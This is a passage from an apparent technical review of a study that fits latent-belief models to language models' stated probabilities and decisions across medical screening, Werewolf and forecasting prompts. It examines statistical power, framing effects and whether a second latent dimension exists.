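which is positive when $p$ is above one third. In the third, the prompt says that failing to screen a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one. Not screening then has an expected cost of $2p$ and screening has an expected cost of $1-p$, so screening is cheaper when $1-p<2p$, which again means that $p$ is above one third. In general, a bet that pays $r$ to 1 and an error cost ratio of $r$ to 1 both correspond to a threshold of $1/(r+1)$. Smolin and Wilder used $r=2$, 4, 9 and 19, for thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

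The three framings are equivalent only for a risk-neutral agent, one that cares about the average payoff and not how much it varies. At $p=0.35$ the 2:1 bet gains 0.05 points on average but loses 65% of the time, so a cautious agent might reasonably decline it.

Every prompt asks the model to reason before it answers. The full design calls for 24,000 answers from each language model.

### The one-dimensional model

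The statistical model starts with a *prior*, the distribution of the latent value $z$ across cases before the analyst has seen any answers. Smolin and Wilder place seven control points at equal intervals on the log-odds scale, fit the logarithm of the density at each point, and join the points with straight lines. Because they don't assume a standard shape, the prior can be concentrated at low values for kidney patients and more even for Werewolf suspects, if that fits the answers better.

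The stated probability fixes the scale of $z$. Smolin and Wilder assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$a_{\text{prob}}\mid z\sim\text{Beta}\big(z\phi,\,(1-z)\phi\big).$$

The distribution of stated probabilities has an average of $z$ and a variance of $z(1-z)/(\phi+1)$, so a larger $\phi$ means more consistent answers. If $z=0.30$ and $\phi=20$, for example, the standard deviation is 0.10, about the spread that Yamin and colleagues found when they repeated a question. The stated probabilities fix the scale of $z$. Without them, we could stretch or shift the log odds of $z$ for every patient, change the decision curves to compensate, and predict the same decisions. If a model overstates the risk for every patient, though, $z$ will also be too high for every patient.

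Each of the thirteen decisions has the logistic curve introduced earlier, with its own intercept $\alpha$ and a positive slope $\beta$. Suppose that the fitted intercept for the 2:1 bet is −1 and the slope is 2. The model is equally likely to accept or decline when $-1+2\log\frac{z}{1-z}=0$, so the log odds of $z$ are 0.5 and

$$z=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5}}\approx 0.62.$$

This is the decision threshold. The model accepts the bet about 8% of the time at $z=0.33$ and about 85% of the time at $z=0.80$. With an intercept of −5 and a slope of 10, the threshold would be the same, but the model would almost always decline the bet at 0.33 and accept it at 0.80.

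The two five-step outputs use an *ordered logit*, which extends the logistic curve to ranked categories:

$$\Pr(a\le k\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\tau_k-\beta\log\frac{z}{1-z})}},\qquad k=1,\dots,4.$$

Each output has four boundaries $\tau_1<\dots<\tau_4$ and one positive slope. Suppose, for illustration, that the slope is 2 and the model is equally likely to answer above or below the four boundaries at $z=0.1$, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. For a patient at $z=0.30$, the model then answers "very unlikely" 6% of the time, "somewhat unlikely" 44%, the middle answer 34%, "somewhat likely" 12% and "very likely" 3%. As $z$ rises, the answers shift towards "very likely".

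### Fitting the curves and predicting new answers

Smolin and Wilder fitted this model separately to each of the 27 combinations of language model and domain. They used about 64% of the cases for fitting, 16% for deciding when to stop fitting, and 20% for testing, or 320, 80 and 100 cases when all 500 were available. Each fit determines 44 numbers: seven for the prior, one for the Beta distribution, 26 for the decisions and ten for the ratings.

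Nobody observes $z$, even for the cases used in fitting. *Maximum marginal likelihood* deals with this by averaging over all the values $z$ could have. For each case $i$ in the training set, the analyst computes how probable the sixteen observed answers would be at a given $z$, weights the result by the prior and adds up over $z$. The fit then chooses the parameters that make the observed answers as probable as possible over all the training cases:

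$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\sum_i\log\int_0^1 P(z;\eta)\prod_{j=1}^{16}\Pr(a_{ij}\mid z,\theta_j)\,dz.$$

Here $\eta$ stands for the seven numbers of the prior, $\theta_j$ for the parameters of output $j$, and $\theta$ for all 44 together. The product over the sixteen answers relies on conditional independence. Smolin and Wilder compute the integral numerically, using 128 values of $z$.

For each test case, they keep the fitted parameters fixed and infer $z$ from one group of outputs by Bayes' rule. This gives a distribution over $z$, because a few noisy outputs cannot determine $z$ exactly. They then predict each output in the other group by averaging its response function over this distribution. They do this in both directions, predicting the thirteen decisions from the three reports and the three reports from the thirteen decisions.

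In the earlier three-value example, $z$ was 0.05, 0.10 or 0.30 equally often, and the predicted chance of accepting the bet was 32% before any answers were known. Suppose the model then reports a probability of 25%, and $\phi$ is 20. The probabilities of the three values become about 2%, 14% and 83%, and this single report raises the predicted chance of accepting the bet to 65%. The actual procedure does the same with a continuous range of values and also uses the two ratings.

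### How well one number predicts

For the highly capable models, the concordance index ranged from about 0.8 to 0.95 in all three domains, and the out-of-sample $R^2$ ranged from about 60% to 90%. Less capable models scored much lower, and scores broadly increased with the models' position on the Artificial Analysis index. Statistical models with a second dimension or more flexible curves had nearly identical scores.

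The curves were also steeper in more capable models. In weaker models, the chance of a yes rose gradually and noisily with $z$. In stronger ones, the curve was closer to a step, and the model nearly always answered no below some value of $z$ and nearly always answered yes above it.

These scores depend partly on the choice of cases. A healthy 30-year-old and an 80-year-old with diabetes are easy to rank by their risk of kidney disease, and a sample with many such contrasts will produce a higher concordance than a sample of similar patients. Some of the scores must also be imprecise. If a model recommends screening for 95 of 100 test patients when the threshold is 5%, the concordance for that decision depends entirely on how the predictions rank the other five.

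The prompts also encourage consistency. In four of the decisions, the model is told to act if a probability exceeds a stated threshold, and the bets and error costs are easy to convert to this form. A model that reasons before answering can write down an estimate of the probability each time and then apply the rule. To do well, it must still reach similar estimates in separate conversations, which a model with no stable view of the case could not do. But the one decision that mentions neither thresholds nor payoffs would be more informative, because the model has to decide for itself how much the probability matters.

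A more basic worry is that we might not need a latent belief at all. An ordinary predictor given the patient's age and medical history, and trained on enough of the model's past decisions, might also predict the model's next decision well. But it would have no relevant information if the next question were about a game of Werewolf, so Smolin and Wilder also tested whether their curves work for questions unlike the ones used to fit them.

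### New framings and new domains

In the main analysis, each decision has its own intercept and slope, and the analyst learns them from examples of the same prompt. This is impossible for a prompt that the analyst has never seen. For the twelve decisions with stated thresholds, bets or costs, Smolin and Wilder therefore fitted a shared curve:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes}\mid z)}{1-\Pr(\text{yes}\mid z)}=\alpha+\beta\left[\log\frac{z}{1-z}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}\right].$$

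$t$ is the threshold that the prompt implies, such as 1/3 for a 2:1 bet. An agent that follows instructions exactly has $\alpha=0$ and a very large $\beta$, so it answers yes whenever $z$ exceeds $t$. If $\alpha$ were −1 and $\beta$ were 2, the model would treat an instructed threshold of 33.3% as if it were 45%, and one of 5% as 8%.

Smolin and Wilder tested three kinds of transfer. They fitted the curve on two framings and predicted decisions in the third, did the same with the three domains, and then combined the two tests so that both the framing and the domain were new. For the most capable models, concordance was close to 1 and $R^2$ was about 0.6 to 0.8, so a curve fitted to decisions about patients and werewolves could predict bets on survey experiments.

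The ranking was even better than in the main analysis, probably because these tests inferred $z$ from other decisions, which are more similar to the decisions being predicted. For example, whether a model screens a patient at a threshold of 20% is strong evidence of whether it will accept a 4:1 bet on him. When Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from the three reports instead, the results were similar, except that $R^2$ was lower for predictions about Werewolf from the other two domains. We would expect high concordance with a lower $R^2$ if the predictions ranked the cases correctly but put the threshold in slightly the wrong place.

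Prediction accuracy fell much more for less capable models in the transfer tests. The analyst could partly predict their decisions from examples of the same prompt, but what the analyst learned from one framing or domain predicted their decisions in another poorly.

### Replacing the other answers with one stated probability

Inferring $z$ from many answers is expensive, so it would be convenient if the model could simply state its belief. Smolin and Wilder compared two predictions of each of the fifteen other outputs. One inferred $z$ from the stated probability alone, and the other used every response except the target. They measured how far each exceeded a concordance of 0.5 and took the ratio:

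$$\frac{\bar c_{\text{probability only}}-0.5}{\bar c_{\text{all other}}-0.5}.$$

If all the other responses gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.86, the ratio would be 0.36/0.40, or 90%. The actual ratio was above 90% for the best models, but for weak models the stated probability was a much worse substitute for the other responses. Comparing $R^2$ instead gave similar results, with an especially large gap for several weaker models in the forecasting domain.

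This result suggests that the sufficiency failures Yamin and colleagues found can have little effect on prediction. For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, adding fourteen more answers improved the ranking of cases only slightly. An analyst predicting which patients a capable model will screen can therefore get most of the available accuracy by asking the model for one number.

### Different thresholds for the same problem

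Stated probabilities can predict decisions well even when the decisions look wrong given those probabilities. For example, with an intercept of −1 and a slope of 2, a model whose stated probability is about 60% accepts the 2:1 bet only 45% of the time, although the bet breaks even at 33.3%.

Smolin and Wilder compared fitted thresholds with instructed ones for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra to see how common such gaps are. Terra's thresholds were closest to the instructed ones. Those of the two weaker models were further off and depended on the framing, even though the three framings describe the same problem. Models often needed a higher probability to say yes when the decision was a bet, which Smolin and Wilder note could be ordinary risk aversion. These framing effects were largely absent in Terra.

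The framing effects are better evidence of odd behaviour than a gap between one fitted threshold and its instruction. Since the stated probability anchors the scale of $z$, a model that exaggerates its probabilities would appear to require too high a probability before acting. For example, if it states 50% when it acts as if the chance were 33%, a true threshold of 33% would be fitted as 50%. But exaggeration would raise the thresholds in all three framings equally, because they share the same $z$, so it cannot explain why a bet has a higher threshold than an instruction to screen.

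Smolin and Wilder conclude that weaker models can also be said to have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. This is a weaker claim than the one they make for capable models. The same latent value seems to be turned into action differently under each framing. In the main analysis, every prompt has its own threshold, so a framing effect that is the same for all patients does not reduce the score. It does reduce the score in the transfer tests, where all framings must share one curve, and this is probably one reason the weaker models did so badly there.

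### Whether decisions contain further information about the truth

None of the results so far depend on whether the models are right. A model that confidently suspected the wrong player in every game could score perfectly if it rated, bet and voted accordingly. Smolin and Wilder use the true answers only to check outcome sufficiency, the condition from Yamin and colleagues that an action should provide no further information about the truth once we know the belief.

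They take the average of the inferred distribution of $z$ as the belief. Let $\pi(z)$ be the share of patients at $z$ whom the model screens, and let $\mu_1(z)$ and $\mu_0(z)$ be the rates of disease among those it screens and those it does not. The size of the violation is the average over patients of

$$\pi(z)\,\big(1-\pi(z)\big)\,\big|\mu_1(z)-\mu_0(z)\big|,$$

divided by the overall rate of disease. For highly capable models, the mean violation was below 5%.

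The difference in disease rates that corresponds to 5% depends on how evenly the decisions are split. Suppose the model screens half the patients at every value of $z$, and 20% of those it screens are ill, compared with 17% of the others. The formula gives $0.25\times0.03=0.0075$, which is about 4% of the overall disease rate of 0.182. If the model instead screens 90% of the patients at each value, the disease rates must differ by about eight percentage points to produce the same 4%. The score can therefore be low even when the two groups differ fairly substantially, if one of them is small.

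Two features of the method bias the estimate in opposite directions. Smolin and Wilder infer $z$ from all sixteen responses, including the decision they are testing, so $z$ already contains some of the information in that decision and the violation looks smaller. The formula also uses an absolute value, so chance differences between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ cannot cancel, and a model with no violation would still get a positive score. With at most about 100 test cases per combination of model, domain and decision, this second effect could be considerable. Smolin and Wilder left out 15 of the 351 combinations because fewer than six cases had one of the two answers.

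### Questions that take only one answer

Each of these prompts ends after one answer, so none requires the model to choose what information to gather next or handle the consequences of an earlier choice. Smolin and Wilder call moving beyond single-shot decisions an important topic for future work, and Wilder writes in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that much remains to be done to extend such tests to more complicated settings.

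The one-number account could work less well for longer tasks because the number may change during the task. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, warn that a model's understanding of the world, as shown in its responses and actions, may silently change as text accumulates in its context. A value of $z$ inferred from sixteen fresh conversations might then poorly predict what the model does after several hours of work on the same case. Smolin and Wilder compared answers that followed different pieces of reasoning about the same case and found that even a short stretch of reasoning can affect the answer.

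The prompts also gave the models little reason to say one thing and do another. Werewolf is a game about lying, but the prompts always put the models in the position of a player who was not a werewolf, and the models answered an analyst's questions instead of talking to the other players. A werewolf who knows that Jamie is innocent may still accuse Jamie in public. To predict both that accusation and a private bet on Jamie's role, an analyst would need to know the player's side as well as the player's belief.

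## Adding a second dimension and flexible response curves

The one-number model predicts the answers of capable language models well, but a richer model might do better. Smolin and Wilder tried two, one with flexible response curves and one with two latent numbers for each case. Neither brought a detectable improvement. How much we can learn from this depends on how small an improvement the comparison could have detected and which second quantities the sixteen prompts could have revealed.

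### Curves that can bend

In the main model, the log odds of a yes are a straight-line function of the log odds of $z$. The flexible version replaces each straight line with a chain of line segments that meet at seven fixed values of $z$, called knots:

$$0.001,\quad 0.03,\quad 0.15,\quad 0.5,\quad 0.85,\quad 0.97,\quad 0.999.$$

The curve's height at each knot is a fitted parameter. Each height must exceed the one before it, so the curve stays monotone. The two five-step outputs also get a bent curve instead of a straight line. The prior and the Beta distribution for the stated probability are unchanged, so $z$ remains on the probability scale.

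For example, suppose a model accepts the 2:1 bet 2% of the time at $z=0.15$ and 95% of the time at $z=0.5$, but its acceptance rate never rises much above 95% because it occasionally misreads the payoffs. A bent curve can fit this with log odds of −4, 3 and 3.1 at the knots 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85, which correspond to acceptance rates of 2%, 95% and 96%. A straight line through the first two points reaches log odds of 10 at $z=0.85$, so it predicts that the model declines the bet there only about once in 20,000 times.

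### Two numbers for each case

Write $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ for the log odds of a case's two latent numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The rule for a yes-or-no decision becomes

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})}=\alpha+\beta_1\ell_1+\beta_2\ell_2.$$

The average stated probability is still $z_1$, so the first number keeps its meaning. The slope on the first number is positive, but the slope on the second can have either sign, so the second number can make one decision more likely and another less likely. The ratings use the same kind of weighted sum.

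The second number might measure how unsuitable a patient seems for screening, apart from his chance of disease. In the kidney domain, nine of the thirteen decisions are about screening and the other four are bets. If $\beta_2$ is −1 for the screening decisions and 0 for the bets, then raising $\ell_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers a 50% chance of screening to 27% and does not change the probabilities for the bets.

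The two numbers also need a joint prior. Smolin and Wilder lay a seven-by-seven grid over the possible pairs, fit the log density at all 49 points and interpolate between them. This lets the two numbers be correlated in almost any way. Each case then requires averaging over 4,096 pairs of values, compared with 128 single values in the main model. Because such a fit can get stuck at a local optimum, they ran each one from three random starting points and kept the run with the highest likelihood on the validation cases.

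This formula cannot represent a second number that measures how firm a belief is. A model might assign each of two players a probability of 20% on average, one because the evidence clearly supports that figure and the other because the model can't make sense of the game. Its answers about the second player would be more scattered. To capture this difference, the second number would have to change the steepness of the curves and the spread of the stated probabilities from case to case. The extension keeps both the same for all cases and lets the second number only raise or lower a decision's log odds.

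### What the extra freedom costs

The table counts the parameters in each version, with the rating boundaries included in the last row before the total.

| Part of the model | Main model | Flexible curves | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| Spread of stated probabilities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thirteen decisions | 26 | 91 | 39 |
| Two ratings | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 44 | 119 | 101 |

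With 320 training cases, the main model has about seven cases per parameter and the other models have about three. Llama 3.1 70B has only about 200 usable training cases for Werewolf, or two per parameter in the two-dimensional model. These ratios make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because each case supplies sixteen answers and neighbouring points on the prior grid have similar effects.

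Still, unneeded parameters make predictions worse. Under the approximation behind the Akaike information criterion, each one lowers the expected log-likelihood of a new case by about $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of training cases. The second dimension adds 57 parameters, so if it is useless, the expected log-likelihood falls by $57/640$, or about 0.09 per case and 0.006 per answer. A real gain of that size would offset this loss, and the two models would appear to predict equally well. Stopping each fit early, as Smolin and Wilder do in their main analysis, would reduce the loss in the larger models, though we can't say by how much.

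Most of the cost comes from the prior, which accounts for 42 of the 57 extra parameters. A second dimension can be much cheaper. Bartolucci, Bacci and Gnaldi (2012), in *MultiLCIRT*, describe models that sort cases into $k$ classes and let each question depend on only one latent trait. For $r$ yes-or-no questions and $s$ traits, the number of parameters is

$$(k-1)+sk+2(r-s).$$

With thirteen decisions and seven classes, the model has 37 parameters for one trait and 42 for two, so the second trait adds only five. The analyst has to assign each question to a trait, and Bartolucci and colleagues' software includes a clustering procedure for this. For the kidney data, an obvious assignment is to give the screening decisions one trait and the bets another. This model would be less flexible than Smolin and Wilder's, but it would overfit less if the two sets of decisions depended on different traits.

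### The comparison

Smolin and Wilder fitted both extensions in all 27 combinations of model and domain and predicted each output from the other fifteen. This design is better for finding a second dimension than their main analysis, which predicts the decisions from the three reports. If a second dimension affects only the screening decisions, the reports contain no information about it, but the eight screening decisions other than the one being predicted can reveal it.

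They describe both extended models as performing nearly identically to the original. They do not say how large a difference would have counted as a gain, and they give no interval or significance test for the differences. So no large improvement appeared, but we don't have an upper limit on how much improvement there might be.

The design also makes a gain from a second dimension harder to find, because the one-dimensional model can partly adapt to a missing dimension. If nine of the decisions depend on the same mixture of risk and unsuitability, the fitted $z$ can follow that mixture and predict those nine well. Most of the error then falls on the bets and the reports, which are a minority of the answers. The stated probability limits this adaptation because its average must equal $z$, but it is only one of the sixteen answers.

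### Second quantities that the data could not show

Suppose that a model has some general disposition, such as caution, that affects decision $j$ with strength $\gamma_j$. Let its level for case $i$ be $c_i$, and split that level into a constant, a part that follows the belief, and a remainder: $c_i=a+b\,\ell_i+e_i$. Substituting this into the logistic curve gives

$$\alpha_j+\beta_j\ell_i-\gamma_j c_i=(\alpha_j-\gamma_j a)+(\beta_j-\gamma_j b)\,\ell_i-\gamma_j e_i.$$

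The intercept absorbs the constant and the slope absorbs the part that varies with the belief, so only $e_i$ can show up in the data as a second dimension.

If the model is equally cautious about every patient, then $e_i$ is always zero. In the first example in this report, the bet had an intercept of 2.77, a slope of 2 and a threshold of 20%. If caution lowers the log odds of accepting by one unit for every patient, the intercept falls to 1.77 and the threshold rises to 29%. We would still find one latent dimension, even though the model is cautious. Smolin and Wilder find higher thresholds for bets in many cases, so their data contain such dispositions. But the count of dimensions does not include them, so finding one dimension is not evidence that a model lacks stable attitudes to risk.

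Even a disposition that varies from patient to patient may be hard to separate from the belief. Older patients are more likely to have kidney disease, and the model may also treat them as frail. If frailty and the log odds of disease are correlated at 0.9, only 19% of the variance in frailty is left to act as a second dimension.

The instructions are a more serious obstacle. A model that follows the thresholds, payoffs and error costs stated in twelve of the thirteen decisions should not let its own view of the value of screening affect its answers. Only the remaining, open decision leaves room for that, and an influence on a single prompt looks the same as noise. In the forecasting domain, the open decision's stated goal is to find the treatment with the largest positive effect, so a model might reasonably consider the likely size of the difference between conditions as well as its direction.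 The other fifteen prompts concern only the direction. A model could therefore sensibly use two numbers per experiment, and this test would still detect only one.

This is a particular problem for capable models, because they follow the stated thresholds more closely. That makes it harder to learn from these prompts whether they have values of their own that vary by case.

This analysis also can't detect quantities that change from one conversation to the next, because each of the sixteen answers about a case comes from a separate conversation. The language model might focus on a patient's age in one conversation and arrive at 30%, then focus on his healthy weight in another and arrive at 12%. That difference in focus can affect only one answer at a time, so the fitted model treats it as random.

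Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then drew five stated probabilities after each piece. About half the variance in the stated probabilities for a given case came from which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. In a further experiment, they used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collected all sixteen answers after each one. Predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when the known answers followed the same piece of reasoning as the answer to be predicted.

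These data would allow a different test of the number of dimensions. If a line of reasoning changes only the model's probability that the patient is sick, one number per conversation should be enough to explain how its sixteen answers differ from those in other conversations. We would need two numbers if the reasoning also changes the weight the model gives to missing a sick patient. For these data, Smolin and Wilder reused the one-dimensional curves from their main analysis and did not fit a second dimension.

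### How large a gain could go unnoticed

Even if the prompts do bring out a second quantity, the test set may be too small to detect it. For a yes-or-no output with a concordance of 0.9, measured on 50 yes cases and 50 no cases, a standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.03. If only five of the 100 answers are yes, or only five are no, the standard error rises to roughly 0.05 to 0.09.

We can estimate the difference between two models more precisely than either score, because both models predict the same answers. A test set with many easy contrasts raises both scores, and this luck cancels when we subtract one from the other. If the two scores have standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the difference is

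$$\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1s_2}.$$

If two scores each have a standard error of 0.03, the standard error of their difference is 0.042 if the scores are uncorrelated but only about 0.01 if their correlation is 0.95. A difference of 0.03 is therefore not necessarily within the noise just because the scores' error bars overlap. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains that DeLong's test, the common test for comparing two concordances, estimates this correlation from the data. The analyst needs both models' individual predictions to run it.

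A gain might also be limited to a few prompts. If a second dimension raises concordance by 0.03 on four of the sixteen outputs and does nothing for the rest, the average rises by

$$\frac{4\times 0.03}{16}=0.0075,$$

which would be hard to see on a plot that runs from 0.5 to 1. Scoring each output separately, as Smolin and Wilder do in this comparison, avoids the dilution but creates another problem. There are 432 combinations of output, model and domain. If each difference had a standard error of 0.015, about 20 of them would reach 0.03 in one direction or the other by chance. To find a real gain on four prompts among these, it would help to say in advance which four.

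Concordance is also insensitive to improvements when the simpler model is already good. Suppose some quantity follows a bell curve and is 0.3 standard deviations higher on average when the answer is yes. By itself, it ranks 58% of pairs correctly. Combining it with an independent predictor of the same kind that already has a concordance of 0.90 raises the concordance only to 0.903.

Medical statisticians have met this problem when testing whether a new blood marker improves a prediction. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, cite a study of prostate cancer in which body mass index was a highly significant predictor in a model that included the established predictors ($p=0.001$). Adding it raised the concordance from 0.718 to 0.725, and the test of that difference gave $p=0.6$.

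Vickers and colleagues then simulated samples of 500 patients with an established marker and a new one. When the new marker differed by 0.2 standard deviations between the two outcome groups, a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under the two models, detected it about 60% of the time. A test of the difference in concordance detected it 20% of the time if the established marker was useless and 10% of the time if it was somewhat informative. They suspect the concordance test did worse mainly because it scores predictions on the same patients used to fit them. Smolin and Wilder score new cases, so the simulated detection rates don't apply to their study. The example with a concordance of 0.90 still applies, because it doesn't depend on reusing data.

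Scores that use the sizes of the predicted probabilities are usually more sensitive, but they can also miss real improvements. *3 reasons why you can’t always use predictive performance* (2015) describes analyses of opinion polls in which clearly better models hardly improved the cross-validated error. If the true share of people who say yes is 40%, a model that predicts 41% is noticeably better than one that predicts 44%. But its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer, is only 0.003 lower per person. That difference would reach two standard errors after about 1,500 answers. A set of 100 test cases with sixteen answers each has 1,600, but the answers about one case are not independent, so even that may be too few.

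### What counts in favour of the null result

With 27 separate comparisons, even a small gain from a second dimension would be detectable if it were consistent. If the second dimension improved the average score by 0.0075 in every combination, with a standard error of 0.005 in each, the mean of 27 independent differences would be nearly eight standard errors above zero. A simpler check is to count how often the model with two dimensions scores higher. If the two models were equally good and the comparisons were independent, it would score higher in 20 or more of the 27 only about 1% of the time.

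The comparisons are not fully independent, since all nine language models answered the same prompts about mostly the same cases, but combining them would still add a good deal of evidence. Smolin and Wilder report no pooled figure. Pooling would also be less useful if the second dimension existed in only one domain, for instance because voting a player out depends on how helpful he has been to the village.

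The transfer tests also support the simple model, without comparing it with a richer one. The shared curve has just two parameters for twelve decisions. If bets depended on a feature of the case that doesn't affect decisions with a stated threshold, an analyst who learned the curve and inferred $z$ without seeing any bets would rank the bets badly. For the most capable models, the ranking was close to perfect. If the concordance for a decision is 0.98, a second dimension can raise it by at most 0.02, however many test cases there are.

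This seems to me the best evidence that capable models have one dimension, at least on these prompts. It doesn't show whether the same is true of less capable models, whose decisions were much harder to predict in new framings and domains. That could be because their answers are random, or because they have a real second dimension that the analyst can't infer from such noisy answers. For those models, the direct comparison is the only evidence for the null result.

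### Planting a second dimension

Running the comparison on data known to have two dimensions is the most direct way to find out what it can detect. The analyst can start with the curves fitted to one language model's kidney answers, add a second dimension of chosen strength to the nine screening decisions, and generate artificial answers for 500 patients. Repeating this many times at several strengths, and fitting both models each time, would show how strong the second dimension must be to produce a visible gain, say, 80% of the time.

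The answer would probably differ between language models. Suppose the second number shifts the log odds of screening by one unit. In a model with a slope of 2, this is equivalent to moving the threshold from 33% to 45%, which changes the answers for many patients. In a model with a slope of 10, it is equivalent to moving the threshold from 33% to only about 36%. Capable models have steep curves, so the same shift in log odds would affect only the few patients near the threshold, and the test would be less likely to detect it.

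Artificial answers test the statistics but not the language model. Testing the model requires a task in which the correct behaviour depends on two numbers. Sarfati et al. (2026) give Llama-3.2 a series of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model continues the series. To do this well, it has to infer both the mean and the standard deviation, and the researchers find internal representations of both.

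We could turn this task into betting questions. Suppose one series has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 5. The next number is more likely to exceed 10 in the first series (50% against 42%) but more likely to exceed 15 in the second (12% against practically zero). A model that predicts both series accurately will therefore prefer the first series for one bet and the second for the other. A one-dimensional fit, which gives each series a single number, cannot reproduce this reversal if its response curves are all increasing. If a two-dimensional fit did no better on questions like these, the comparison would be too weak to detect a second dimension.

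*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) applies the same idea to text that resembles ordinary language. It generates text that depends on a hidden variable chosen by the experimenter, then trains a small language model on it to see whether the model tracks the variable. It also discusses earlier work in which several hidden processes shaped the text at once and the trained network kept a separate belief about each. With two planted variables, an experimenter would know the right number of dimensions before asking the model any questions.

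### Setting a limit on the gain

To claim that two models predict equally well, an analyst should state beforehand the smallest difference that would matter, called the *equivalence margin*, and then show that the data rule out a difference that large. Suppose the margin is a gain of 0.01 in concordance and the observed gain is 0.001. With a standard error of 0.004, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is 0.0076, so the data rule out a gain that matters. With a standard error of 0.01, the upper end is 0.017, so they don't.

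*Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma* takes a similar approach. None of its six blood-count measures added significantly to the existing predictors, and the study reports intervals for the change in concordance to bound the gain that the data still allow. It describes these intervals as approximate when the true gain may be zero. *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* likewise reports that the usual normal approximation can be unreliable when the models make very similar predictions, when a model is misspecified, or when the dataset is small. A comparison of two nearly identical models on 100 cases has at least the first of these problems and possibly all three.

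Smolin and Wilder could reuse the resampling method from their check on whether decisions contain further information about the truth. In that check, they drew 2,000 random resamples of the test cases and used the same resample for every prompt. Here, they could score both models on each resample and record the difference. They could also rotate the test set so that each of the 500 cases is in it once, which would cut the standard error by a little more than half.

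The right margin depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict a model's next decision may not care about a gain of 0.01. For someone asking how many quantities the model uses, the average gain matters less than whether a few specific decisions share something that the belief doesn't capture.

### Looking for what the belief leaves out

A more direct test of that second question checks conditional independence. The analyst can subtract the predicted probability of a yes from each actual answer and check whether the residuals for each pair of outputs are correlated across cases. Sixteen outputs give 120 pairs.

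Suppose that, given $z$, the model would be equally likely to say yes or no to each of two screening prompts for a group of patients. If an unmodelled second number raises both log odds by one unit for half of these patients and lowers them by one unit for the other half, the rates of yes are 73% and 27%, and the leftovers have a correlation of 0.21. Across all patients the correlation would be smaller, since most are further from the threshold. With 500 cases, the standard error of one correlation is about 0.045, but many pairs can be checked together. If the second number concerns screening, the leftovers should be positively correlated in all 36 pairs of screening decisions, but not in pairs that combine a screening decision with a bet.

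This would show up even if the average concordance hardly changed. The analyst would need to simulate data from the fitted one-dimensional model to know what to expect by chance, because errors in the inferred $z$ also create small correlations.

Another option is a test that compares likelihoods, which Vickers and colleagues recommend over a test on the concordance for a new marker. The standard version doesn't quite apply to a new latent dimension, because if the dimension's slopes are all zero, its prior has no effect on the data and the usual reference distribution is wrong. Simulation can supply the right one. Comparing likelihoods on held-out answers avoids this problem. Smolin and Wilder must have computed something very similar, since they used validation likelihood to choose among the three runs of each two-dimensional fit.

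### Letting the data choose the number

So far the choice has been between one dimension and two, but psychologists often start with no fixed number in mind. The 2021 survey *Item Response Theory* describes two commonly used criteria that reward fit and penalise extra parameters. For the kidney data, the two-dimensional model would be better under the Akaike criterion if it raised the log-likelihood of the 320 training cases by more than 57, one unit for each extra parameter. The Bayesian information criterion has a larger penalty and would require a rise of about 164. The two criteria could easily lead to different choices, so an analyst should pick one before seeing the results.

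Chen, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis*, use held-out prediction instead. They randomly divide the individual answers into five groups, so that each person usually has some answers in every group. For each candidate number of dimensions, they fit the model to four groups and predict the fifth, repeating this until they have predicted every group. They then choose the number with the smallest total squared error. On a 79-question personality questionnaire designed to measure three traits, this method gave three dimensions.

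It also did well on simulated data. When the true number of dimensions was three and the candidates were two, three and four, it was right every time. When the true number was ten, it was right in 68% of simulations with 100 questions and 1,000 people, in 86% with 100 questions and 2,500 people, and always in the larger settings. But all of these simulations had at least 100 questions. *Determining the Number of Factors in High-dimensional Generalised Latent Factor Models* (Chen and Li, 2020) proposes a criterion that is guaranteed to find the right number only as the numbers of people and questions both increase without limit.

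Sixteen prompts are few by these standards, and adding more patients would not fully make up for that. If only two prompts depend on some second quantity, an analyst looking at one of them can infer that quantity for each patient only from the noisy answer to the other, however many patients there are. The quantity would be far easier to find if ten prompts depended on it.

### Making a second quantity vary

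All of these methods would work better on prompts where a second quantity could affect the choice. That quantity needs to vary, not be too closely tied to the risk of disease, and be relevant to several prompts. The existing patient data may not meet these conditions, but an experimenter who writes the cases can ensure all three.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) uses cases of this sort, in which models choose between two invented profiles, each described by several attributes that come in degrees. In the kidney setting, one attribute could be the risk of disease, set through age and medical history. Another could be how much the patient would benefit from an early diagnosis, which would be greater for a patient willing to start any treatment his doctor suggests than for one who has said he would refuse them all. If each attribute had four levels and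 all sixteen combinations had the same number of patients, the two attributes would be uncorrelated.

The prompts would also have to leave the decision to the model, without stating a threshold or a cost. The experimenter could ask whether to screen the patient, whether to give him the last appointment of the week, whether to call him if he misses it, and whether to repeat an unclear test. The bets and the stated probabilities would stay the same.

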